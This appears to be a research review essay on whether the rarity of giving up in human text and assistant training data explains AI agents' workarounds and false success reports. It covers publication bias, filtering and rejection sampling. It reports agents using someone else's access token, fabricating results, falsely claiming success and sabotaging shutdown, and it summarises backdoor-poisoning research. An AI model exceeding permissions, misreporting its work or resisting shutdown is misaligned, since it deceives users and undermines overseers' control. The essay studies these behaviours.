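# Scarcity of giving up and admitting failure in human text and assistant training data

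## What is claimed about failure in training data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents regularly meet obstacles that they have no proper way to remove. Some then find a way around the obstacle, or report a success they did not achieve, when a careful employee would stop and report the problem. One proposed explanation is that models have few examples of admitting failure or giving up to learn from, because people seldom write about abandoning a task and the example conversations used to train AI assistants seldom end with "I could not do this".

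Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a file on a company website, but the publishing command fails because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent can stop and tell the user. It can retry, which is sensible only if the error might be temporary. It can look for a workaround, meaning a method the user did not intend or allow for getting the requested result, such as using a colleague's login. Or it can falsely report that the file is online.

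Workarounds of this kind happen in practice. In its February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a user who asked the model to submit a code change on the software site GitHub. The model had no login, and instead of asking the user for one, it searched an internal system, found an access token it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. False reports happen too. Mitchell (2025), in *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* ("Why AI chatbots lie"), described a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and received perfectly formatted but entirely invented results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured false reports of success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where completion is judged by the state of a database rather than by what the agent says. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion,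 false success made up 75.8% of failures.

### Imitation or goal pursuit

The completion-script hypothesis is the view that agents work around obstacles because they imitate how helpful assistants finish tasks, not because they pursue goals of their own. On this view, an agent that works around a missing permission is continuing a familiar kind of text, in which someone makes a request, a difficulty comes up, and the task still gets finished.

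Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), give the fullest statement of the general imitation view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One can then predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what that character would do. Their theory is broader than the completion-script hypothesis and does not depend on failure being rare in text. It also allows for goals, because a simulated character can have agency, which they define roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They leave open whether the underlying model has any agency outside the character.

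The rival view is that workarounds show goal pursuit. The 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* is its classic statement. It argues that a system that completes long tasks in a world full of surprises has to keep returning to its target despite obstacles. The essay calls this "wanting" in a behaviorist sense and makes no claim about inner feelings. Nobody would call an ordinary blender eager to blend apples, but the word would start to fit a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. On this account, the skill that gets an agent past a broken tool also gets it past a permission error, and a person trying to switch the agent off becomes another obstacle. The essay adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for.

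Both views figured in a 2025 dispute over shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a series of math problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* rebuilt the set-up. The model fetches problems one at a time with a command, and on the third call it learns that the next call will shut it down, before it has submitted any answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro made that next call at once in only 7% of 1,000 episodes. Even looking at a file first counted as non-compliance, so the other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage. Compliance rose to 84% when the researchers warned the model in the first message that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply. It reached 100% when they made clear that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and stayed at 100% when they added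 that the model would be wiped and replaced. When the model did not comply in the version with the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

A commenter replied that this missed the point, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal (theorists call this instrumental convergence), and a model that drops the idea when told to may still have reasoned its way to it. Another participant distinguished a model that resists a shutdown because it would stop the current task from one that tries to preserve itself whatever the task, and argued that the first kind is enough to explain the experiment. The first commenter did not think this distinction lowered the risk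 much, since a system that rediscovers the value of staying on in every session will act much like one with a lasting drive. They still disagreed over whether a developer who can set a model's goals in plain language can also set limits that way and have them hold.

That exchange leaves the completion-script hypothesis less settled than it may seem. Google DeepMind gave evidence that the model was serving the user's goal, but did not show why finishing the task weighed so heavily against a plain instruction to allow the shutdown. Imitation could explain this, but so could rewards for finished tasks. The argument over Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, leaves the same question open. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quoted Anthropic's judgment that the model's misconduct reflected "attempts to solve a user-provided task at hand by unwanted means" and no hidden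 goal, and responded that researchers have feared exactly this failure for decades. Anthropic has since used the term "recklessness" for a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes an intermediate possibility, in which systems seek reward or success on the current task and have little ambition beyond it. Such a system pursues a goal, so the completion-script hypothesis would be wrong about it. From outside, though, it would look much like a system that fits the hypothesis, because neither would leave a task unfinished.

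### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and failure can go missing at any of them.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents drawn from a vast collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has no fixed role and will continue any kind of text, whether a recipe, a quarrel or a suicide note. It can already serve as a crude assistant if its input begins with the right text. Marks and colleagues cite early work that used fourteen sample conversations to do this. The samples make a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model itself.

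Next, developers collect supervised examples, which are requests paired with good responses written by people or other models, and train the model to predict the responses. If every example ends with the request fulfilled, the model learns that such conversations end that way.

In preference training, raters compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers often train a reward model on these judgments, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Raters who prefer a confident answer to an honest "I couldn't" may unintentionally teach the assistant that preference.

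The last stage is reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a check such as a suite of software tests scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. If the check measures only whether the task is done, a model that stops and admits failure scores no higher than one that botches the attempt. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without justification, since an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores well, while one that pauses to ask may score poorly or not be counted at all.

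It is hard to explain what models learn from graded tasks by imitation alone, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Marks and colleagues note that randomly initialized networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy. They still expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, since that is the easier way to fit the training. A reader commenting on the forum version of their essay, *The persona selection model*, raised the opposing prediction that reinforcement learning on a large enough scale will distort the character. The Anthropic researchers say their theory has not seemed less useful to them after a year of much heavier reinforcement learning, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

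### Kinds of not finishing

Writers on this subject often cite a study of one behavior as evidence about another. The table uses the publishing case to distinguish five of these behaviors.

| Term | Meaning | In the publishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Ending work on a task before it is done, with or without telling anyone | The agent stops after the error |
| Admitting failure | Telling the person who set the task that it is not done, or not fully done | The agent writes that the file is not online, and why |
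| Refusal | Declining a request at the outset, usually for reasons of safety or policy | The agent will not publish the file because it holds medical records |
| Abstention | Answering "I don't know" or "this cannot be determined" | The user asks who controls the site, and the agent says it cannot tell |
| Recovery | Noticing a mistake or dead end, going back and trying another way | The agent sees that it chose the wrong folder and uses the right one |

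Agents do sometimes give up, and they can do so without admitting failure. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, says that language models give up too soon. When a first experiment returns a negative result, the system declares the idea infeasible and stops, where a human researcher would suspect a bug. It also warns that quitting can look like progress, in which case the system gives up without admitting it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* similarly reports that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after barely exploring.

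Refusals are a poor proxy for giving up or admitting failure. Developers deliberately include refusals in training data, but a dataset with thousands of them may not contain a single example of an assistant trying a task, getting stuck and saying so.

The term "abstention" also needs care, because researchers use it broadly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies it to agents that should hold back from acting, which covers more than answering "I don't know". It tested agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should not, and none passed 60% on its paired measure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on holding back. Skill at solving tasks did not predict restraint. Agents averaged 61% when they lacked a capability, 40% when information was missing and 33% when the request contradicted itself. The agent that cannot publish its file lacks a permission, which is closest to lacking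 a capability, the easiest of these cases, so a low score on contradictory requests would be weak evidence about it.

### Three claims in one

The argument from scarcity contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Human writing rarely shows people giving up.
2. Assistant data rarely shows it, and raters mark it down.
3. This scarcity causes agents to work around obstacles and to report false successes.

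Any of these claims could be true without the others. Human writing might often describe people quitting, while assistant data rarely does because developers select successful attempts for training. Failure might be scarce in both kinds of text, and the shortage might still have no effect if grading on success would produce the same workarounds by itself. Counting documents can support the claims about human and assistant text, but establishing the causal claim requires changing the data, holding the rest of training fixed, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to expect an effect. Adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave correspondingly better or worse. But that experiment tested good and bad conduct broadly, not what an agent does when it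 is stuck.

### Why overall rarity is not enough

The share of all documents that show someone giving up can mislead, even when counted correctly, because a text predictor learns what tends to follow the text it has just read. Suppose that 2,000 of 1,000,000 documents show a writer who is stuck on a task, and that the writer gives up in 1,200 of them. Giving up then appears in only 0.12% of all documents, but in 60% of those where the writer is stuck.

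The arithmetic of training gives the same answer. Let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to giving up once it has read that the writer is stuck. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so the stuck documents contribute a total penalty of

−1,200 log *q* − 800 log(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when 1,200/*q* = 800/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.6. The other 998,000 documents do not enter the formula. Add another million documents in which nobody is stuck, and the overall rate halves to 0.06% while *q* stays where it was. (A real model does not estimate each such probability separately, and what it learns in one setting spills over into similar ones, so 60% is an idealization.)

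The scarcity argument can still hold, but only in a narrower form. When a model plays an assistant, its context includes a request from someone and a helpful assistant dealing with it, as well as the fact that the writer is stuck. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 stuck writers are working on another person's request, and that only 5 of those 100 give up. The rate in that setting is 5%, even though 60% of all stuck writers give up. The hypothesis depends on a low rate among people or assistants who are stuck on a task someone else has set them, and few document counts are detailed enough to show it.

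A model can learn a pattern even when it makes up a small share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted documents in pretraining text to teach models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. About 250 documents worked similarly well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This suggests that a share of 0.12% does not by itself prevent a model from learning a pattern. It does not show that 1,200 varied stories would teach a model when to quit, because the planted documents are far more uniform than people's accounts of being stuck.

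## How often human writing shows people failing or giving up

People write about only a small part of what they do, and whether they write about an attempt depends partly on how it turned out. Someone who repairs an old radio may post the method online, but someone who fails and throws the radio away probably won't post anything. A language model is trained on what gets posted, so failure can be much rarer in its training data than in people's lives, even if every post is accurate.

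### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at a task, and 600 succeed while 400 fail. If they write about half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, they produce 300 accounts of success and 20 of failure. Failures would then make up about 6% of the accounts, compared with 40% of the attempts.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of failures divided by the number of successes. If people write up a fraction *r* of failures and a fraction *s* of successes, then

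odds of failure in text = odds of failure in life × *r*/*s*.

In the example, the odds in life are 400/600, or 0.67, and *r*/*s* is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The odds in text are therefore 0.067, or 20 to 300.

Whether written accounts underrepresent failure depends only on the ratio between the rates at which people write up failures and successes. If 40% of attempts failed and people wrote up 5% of their successes and 5% of their failures, failures would still make up 40% of the accounts. Evidence that most failures go unrecorded therefore does not show that text is skewed, unless one also knows what share of successes go unrecorded.

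The ratio can also be greater than one. Newspapers cover plane crashes and ignore safe landings, so a reader who knew aviation only from the news would think it far more dangerous than it is. Language researchers use the term "reporting bias" for a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them. This bias favors whatever seems worth mentioning, whether success or failure.

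### Results that scientists do not publish

Some of the best measurements of selection come from science, because researchers sometimes have to register a study before they know how it will turn out. Others can then check which studies never led to a paper. Most of this work compares positive results, where the data supported the researchers' hypothesis, with null or negative results, where the data did not.

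In *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. The frequency of positive results grew by over 22% in relative terms during that period. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* gives this increase as a rise in the positive share from 70% to 86%, so the negative share fell by more than half, from 30% to 14%. But the absolute number of negative results did not fall. Training data made up of these papers would contain as many negative results from the later years as from the earlier ones, but among many more positive ones.

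Researchers may get mostly positive results because they test ideas they already have good reason to believe, so a high share of positive results does not prove that negative results are missing. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) partly addressed this problem by comparing ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal decides to publish after reviewing the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. The study covered all 71 registered reports then published in psychology and 152 ordinary papers that the researchers found by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

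Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of that difference. *Preregistration in practice* lists two other comparisons with smaller gaps. One found 79% positive results in ordinary papers and 64% in preregistered ones, and the other found 66% and 48%. Both included studies with a plan filed in advance but no promise of publication, so a disappointing result could still go unpublished.

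In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits examined unpublished studies as well as published ones. They used TESS, a program funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. TESS keeps a list of every experiment, including those that were never published. They followed 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searched for resulting papers, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none.

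Researchers never wrote up 31 (65%) of the 48 experiments with null results, compared with 4 (4%) of the 91 with strong results. Null results made up 22% of all the experiments, 10% of those written up and 9% of those published, so nearly all the loss happened before any editor saw a paper.

The emails are the closest this research comes to a record of people giving up. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had a null result and had not written a paper about it. Fifteen had abandoned the project because they thought nobody would publish it, even when they found the result interesting. Nine had turned to other work. Two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples. These researchers freely admitted giving up when asked, but they did so in private emails that would not normally end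 up in training data.

Selection was much stronger in a set of drug trials. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, they published only 3 as negative and another 5 as if they were positive. Without the other 12 studies, 39% of the trials were negative, but only 7% of the published accounts reported a negative result. These figures are very close to those in the invented example above.

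Selection removes accounts of failure, and the five recast studies add documents that present a failure as a success. Choosing an easy comparison can have a similar effect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak versions of those methods. Scientific writing therefore gives a model few honest reports of failure and some misleading reports of success.

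*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in economics. It traced 5,057 hypotheses from 317 studies that economists registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results. But 64% of those results were null, and there was little evidence that null results were more likely to be missing. In the formula, *r* and *s* were both low and roughly equal.

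The same researchers then ran an experiment in which contacting study authors directly raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 6.2 percentage points. Raising awareness alone had no significant effect, and also offering research assistance to those contacted did not help further. This fits the researchers' conclusion that much of the non-reporting has causes other than a wish to hide null results. It is less clear how visible the null results are to readers, because there were about 16 hypotheses per study, and many of the nulls may be single rows in a table, in papers that mainly discuss something that worked.

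### From publication bias to language models

Two papers from 2026 argue that language models inherit the optimism of published science. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap" for a body of literature as

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate).

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that replicated in a well-known project. The gap is therefore 0.56, compared with estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan presents all three gaps as order-of-magnitude estimates, and chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented.

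A large gap Δ means that a reader of the literature, human or machine, will trust too many claims. It does not measure the selection described so far, in which people who knew they had failed kept quiet, because scientists whose findings later fail to replicate usually believed them when they wrote the paper and so had no failure to report.

Lee predicts more directly that models trained mostly on positive results will overestimate the chance that an experiment succeeds. The paper has no data on this but proposes a test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show a model only what was known at the start of each, and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. Even a clear result would apply only to the model's forecasts about medicine, because an agent could be too optimistic about drug trials and still report honestly when its own command fails.

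A further limitation is that publication bias is only indirect evidence about how people write when they cannot do what they set out to do. It shows that people tend not to write about outcomes that disappoint them. But a scientist who runs a sound study, finds no effect and reports this has finished the task, which was to find out whether the effect exists. In the terms used for blocked agents, the scientist has neither given up nor admitted failure.

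### Failures that people keep to themselves

*Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) studied the reluctance to share failure more directly. The researchers asked 57 schoolteachers to describe a recent failure and a recent success at work, then choose which story the researchers should pass on to teachers at other schools. Thirty-nine teachers (68%) chose the success. In a similar study of 130 people trying to lose weight, 62% chose to share a success.

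Sharing was anonymous in both cases, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the whole reason. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach suggest that people don't notice how much a failure can teach, and they tested this with quizzes about the symbols of an invented script. Each question had two possible answers, so when participants found out that they had got every answer on one quiz wrong, they could work out all the right ones. They received no feedback on the other quiz and learned nothing from it. When participants were asked which set of symbols they could usefully tell others about, only 28% picked the set they had failed. In another group, the researchers pointed out that a wrong answer reveals the right one, and 76% picked the failed set.

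If this explanation is right, the shortage of failure should be worst in writing meant to help the reader, because that is where writers leave out whatever seems useless. This is especially relevant to assistants, whose job is to help. Still, in one version of a game with three boxes, most players (59%) chose to share a failure by telling the next player where the losing box was, which was the more useful clue. The researchers emphasize the 41% who did not.

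A later paper, *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler and three co-authors, 2026), compared how often people think things fail with how often they actually do in more than 30 areas of life. According to a blog summary of the same name (2026), things failed about 61% of the time on average, while people guessed 41%. Participants estimated that National Hockey League teams lose 44% of their games, although every game has one winner and one loser.

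The team then looked for the source of the error in what people read. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*, reports that they searched about 2.4 million news articles, plus social media and online reviews, and found that all of them underrepresented failure. When the team varied what participants read, reviews or headlines that played down failure made their estimates worse, and an accurate selection made them better. In the most striking case in the blog summary, enthusiastic Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil cut people's estimate of how often it fails to work from 30% to 7%, when the true figure was 52%.

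Readers in this experiment picked up a false rate from a skewed set of texts, which is a human version of the first step in the scarcity argument. The experiment also shows that the skew depends on custom. Kara-Yakoubian notes that the usual pattern weakened or reversed for subjects people had begun to discuss openly, such as sexual misconduct after #MeToo. Most participants came from Western, educated populations, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

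*Hidden failures* also reports some cruder counts. A Google search for "success" gave 1.28 billion results and one for "failure" gave 553 million. The New York Times had published about 596,000 articles on success since 1851 and 370,000 on failure, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. These counts are weak evidence, because they include pages about heart failure under "failure" and pages that say "without success" under "success". They do at least show that failure is not rare in public writing.

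The table compares some of these findings using the formula. It shows what share of accounts would describe failures if 40% of attempts failed, given the rates at which people published or shared failures and successes in each case. For the survey experiments, only strong results count as successes, and mixed results are left out.

| Case | Failures published or shared | Successes published or shared | Failures as a share of accounts |
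|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Antidepressant trials | 13% | 97% | 8% |
| Survey experiments | 21% | 62% | 18% |
| Teachers' stories | 32% | 68% | 24% |
| Registered economics studies | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 40% |

The invented example is therefore an extreme case. Selection as strong as in the antidepressant trials would make failure uncommon in text, while selection like the teachers' would leave it in about a quarter of all accounts. The teachers' figure may also be too high for ordinary writing, because the researchers asked every teacher to write down a failure, and most people who fail at something are never asked to do so.

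### Writing that exists because something failed

Scientists can report null results outside journals. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, on a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, reports that 68% of the researchers who had produced null results had shared them in some form, while only 30% had submitted them to a journal. These figures rely on the researchers' recollections, but they suggest that a count based on journals misses many failures that people describe elsewhere.

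Outside science, people produce some kinds of writing because something went wrong, which makes failure more common in those texts than in life. Programmers post questions on help forums when their code does not run, and engineers write incident reports after a service breaks down. Suppose a company updates its software 1,000 times and 10 of the updates cause a breakdown. If the engineers write reports only on the breakdowns, all of the reports concern failure, though only 1% of the updates failed.

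So a large collection of web pages and books contains plenty of failure. Much less of it shows what an agent should do when it is blocked, because these kinds of writing differ in how the trouble ends and who is told about it.

A forum question usually starts with the writer telling people who might be able to help that they are stuck, which is close to how an agent that lacks a permission should behave. But the page ends in success if somebody supplies the answer, and otherwise it stops without showing whether the writer found a solution, paid an expert or dropped the project. A model trained on an unanswered question learns no words for giving up from it. Abandoned software projects often look the same, with an ordinary change as the last entry and no announcement that the work has ended.

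Public lists of bugs and requested features come closer. Software maintainers sometimes close a request with the label "won't fix", so the page shows one person asking for something and another saying plainly that it will not be done. Often this is a refusal, because the maintainer has decided not to try. But some of these discussions follow a real attempt and may include a long explanation of why it did not work.

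Incident reports contain clear admissions of failure, often to the customers or managers relying on the service, but engineers usually write them after repairing the fault, so the reports describe a recovery. Diaries and essays about leaving a doctoral program or closing a business describe giving up itself, sometimes including months of hesitation, but the writer is usually abandoning their own project and nobody is waiting for the result. Fiction includes every kind of failure and giving up, such as a messenger who returns to say that the gate was shut, but the admission is one line in a story that continues.

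How-to writing, by contrast, tends to omit failure. People usually write a recipe or a software guide after they have found a method that works, and they leave out the wrong turns because the reader has no use for them. Failed attempts are therefore missing from within documents, as well as going unpublished as documents of their own. Mathematicians also leave them out of finished proofs, and cooks edit them out of videos. Even when scientific papers contain negative findings, Chauhan notes, those findings are less likely to appear in the title, abstract or keywords, where a search would pick them up.

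Advice on how to succeed is probably skewed in the same direction, but by how much is uncertain. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* gives examples such as a newspaper article on the morning habits of 300 "high achievers", but notes that without a systematic survey it is hard to say how common such stories are compared with other explanations of success. They are at least common enough to have inspired a small literature criticizing them.

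The evidence suggests that people seldom write about failure in certain kinds of text. Most of the measured gaps come from writing in which people present a result or pass on a lesson, and the pattern extends to some extent to news coverage and social media. In forums, bug lists and incident reports, however, failure is the usual subject.

Public writing of all kinds may well contain few examples of people admitting to someone that they couldn't do a task they had attempted for that person. This would be mainly because people say it in private, and less because they avoid saying it. An employee tells a manager in a meeting or a short message, and a builder telephones the customer. Franco and colleagues also got their candid replies privately, by writing to people individually. If most such admissions never reach the web, a model's training data could include millions of accounts of failure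 but few of this kind. This is a plausible guess about where people make these admissions, and it needs a count of actual training text to support it.

### Counting failure in training text

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) measured how often mathematical text shows the habits of good problem solvers. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text used to train language models, and used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to look for four behaviors in each document. Two of these are relevant here: verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (dropping an approach on finding that it does not work). Both were infrequent, even in text chosen for its mathematical content. The researchers then trained models on text with more of these behaviors, and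 a later section covers the results.

The finding fits the account of how-to writing above, since mathematical pages mostly present solutions without the author's false starts. But Gandhi and colleagues counted recovery rather than giving up, since a writer who says "This approach won't work because..." and tries another is still working on the problem.

Their measure was also the average number of times a behavior occurs per document. Many mathematical pages state a definition or work through an easy example, and contain no mistake to recover from. A low average could mean that writers rarely recover from their errors, or that they rarely show errors at all.

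A direct count of how often people give up would need a random sample of general training text, including forums, fiction and correspondence as well as mathematics. A classifier, probably another language model, would look for passages in which someone tries to do something and gets stuck. For each passage, it would record whether another person had set the task and whether the person who got stuck finishes it as intended, uses a workaround or gives up, or the text breaks off. If they give up, it would also record whether they tell whoever set the task. The study would then report the share of people stuck on someone else's task who give up.

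Such a count could be far too high, because even a low error rate can produce many false positives when the event is rare. Suppose that 200 of 200,000 documents show somebody giving up, and that the classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 180 documents correctly and 1,998 by mistake, so the uncorrected count would be about eleven times the true number. People would have to read a sample of the flagged documents to estimate the false positives, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many the classifier missed.

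The sample would also have to be large. In the invented figures used earlier, only 100 of 1,000,000 documents showed a writer stuck on another person's task. With 100 cases, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Narrowing that range to within one percentage point of the measured rate would take around 1,800 cases. Finding them would mean classifying about 18 million documents, 90 times as many as Gandhi and colleagues did. Searching first for phrases such as "I gave up" or "couldn't get it to work" would save most of the reading, but it would miss writers who described giving up in other words or just stopped writing.

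## How failed attempts are removed from assistant and agent training data

Developers select training data for assistants deliberately, whereas people writing on the web mostly leave out their failures without planning to. Many developers publish their selection rules, so readers can see where failures are removed without classifying millions of documents. These published rules come mainly from open projects and academic groups. Companies rarely disclose how they train their strongest agents, as Zhang, Ou and colleagues note in *Marathoner* (2026).

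### Choosing requests and writing answers

Developers remove many occasions for failure from supervised data when they choose which requests to include. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of models with openly released training data, documents this choice. For web search examples, the developers used GPT-5 to keep only questions that required a search and had verifiable answers. They also removed or reduced the number of requests that do not suit a text model, such as requests to generate a photo, which the model would have had to answer by saying it could not do the task. In informal tests, they found that having fewer of these unsuitable requests improved the model's behavior.

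Developers used to hire people to write the responses, but now they mostly use another model and check that it has actually answered. For some of the programming problems in Olmo 3, the developers had a model write up to 16 responses each and kept those that passed automatically generated tests. When the reasoning on a math problem broke off before reaching a solution, they generated it again with twice as much space and discarded the example if it was still unfinished, so attempts that ran out of space were left out of the data.

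### Phrase filters in chat data

In 2023, developers of small open chat models often trained them on conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started with UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million such conversations. After training on all of it, their model tended to begin answers with disclaimers such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user had asked how to clean a car. They applied several filters to favor helpful answers and remove unwanted ones, which left about 200,000 conversations. They did not report how many of the removed conversations contained a disclaimer, so these figures don't show how common disclaimers were.

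The filtering of data for WizardLM, another chat model of that time, is easier to inspect. GPT-3.5 again wrote the training set's 70,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Another developer published a version without "moralizing" responses, so that people could train a model with no built-in restrictions. In May 2023, Willison compared the two files in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* and found that the new version had 15,026 fewer rows, a cut of about 21%. The developer's script deleted responses that contained any phrase from a long list, which included "I cannot assist" and "I'm sorry," but also the single word "respectful".

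In one deleted example, the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but did not supply the text. The assistant apologized, explained that it could not answer without the text, and asked for it. The script deleted the example because of the apology, though an agent that lacks a permission ought to reply in much the same way.

Vicuna, a third early chat model, was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. It too got an "unfiltered" dataset. In *sharegpt dataset*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, winglian asked for a model based on that dataset because it had fewer "as an AI model" replies.

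Developers wrote these filters because early chat data contained many apologies and disclaimers. In UltraChat, they were common enough that the model copied them into answers where they made no sense. Statements about what the assistant could not do became scarce in some datasets only because developers filtered them out.

Two more recent recipes list no filter of this kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an agent model, reports 871,000 examples left after the removal of repetitive text, harmful content, personal information, unnatural mixtures of languages and anything that overlapped with benchmark questions. The Olmo 3 developers filtered out examples with problems such as unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning, wrong answers and mentions of other AI companies. The rule against naming other companies may still remove some statements of inability, since assistants often name their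 maker when they explain what they cannot do. But the rule against wrong answers probably matters more now, and developers apply it most strictly to agents.

### Rejection sampling

To train an agent on examples, developers need trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps on a task. The usual way to get them is rejection sampling, which works as follows:

1. Collect tasks that come with an automatic check of the result, such as a suite of software tests.
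2. Let a capable "teacher" model attempt each task *k* times.
3. Run the check on every attempt.
4. Discard the attempts that fail, and train the new model to predict the teacher's actions in the rest.

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common extension in which the newly trained model makes its own attempts, the developers add the successful ones to the training data, and the cycle repeats.

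If the teacher succeeds at a task with probability *p*, an average of *kp* of *k* attempts are kept. The table shows the result for three tasks with eight attempts each.

| Teacher's success rate | Average number kept | Average number discarded | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 | Almost zero |
| 20% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 17% |
| 0% | 0 | 8 | 100% |

On average, 8 of the 24 attempts remain. The easiest task accounted for a third of the attempts but supplies 80% of the training data, and the impossible task no longer appears in it.

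Suppose the teacher reported that it had not finished in half of the 16 failed attempts and falsely reported success in the other half. Filtering removes all 16, because the check tests only the state of the software or the final answer, not whether the report was true. In the formula for the odds of failure in written accounts, *r*, the fraction of failures that get recorded, is therefore zero, so the share of failures in the data is also zero, however honest the teacher was.

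If the check used in rejection sampling is accurate, every claim of success left in the data is true, so the data does not directly teach an agent to lie. But it also contains no runs that ended with the agent still stuck. The new model has to handle that situation by generalizing from successful runs or from other training.

Some workarounds, however, can remain in the data. If the teacher published a file using a colleague's login, and the check tested only whether the file was online, the run would be kept as a good example.

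Some developers add a second check on how the agent reached its answer. For *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a project on agents that search with images and text, Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each question. The developers discarded every attempt with a wrong answer. A second model then judged whether the agent had used its tools properly, reasoned consistently from the results and avoided pointless repetition in the remaining attempts. This left 36,592 attempts. *OneSearch-VL* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which also rejects attempts without a valid final response. This second check might catch the borrowed login, but it cannot keep an honest report of failure in the data, because it is applied only to attempts with correct answers.

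### What developers discard

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call training on runs selected by rejection sampling, which discards failed runs, a standard method for agents. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes successful trajectories as the usual units for imitation, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same filter in its worked example of making agent data.

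Removing failed attempts discards a large share of the data collected. SWE-smith contains about 25,000 attempts at software engineering tasks, and Slinko and colleagues report that 61% of them failed and so went unused in the original training. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) estimates that standard pipelines waste 60–75% of the trajectories they collect. Lan and colleagues used WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. GPT-4 succeeded on about 35% of the training tasks, so the other 65% initially had no successful example for a smaller model to learn from. After further rounds in which the smaller model made its own attempts, roughly half of those tasks were still unsolved.

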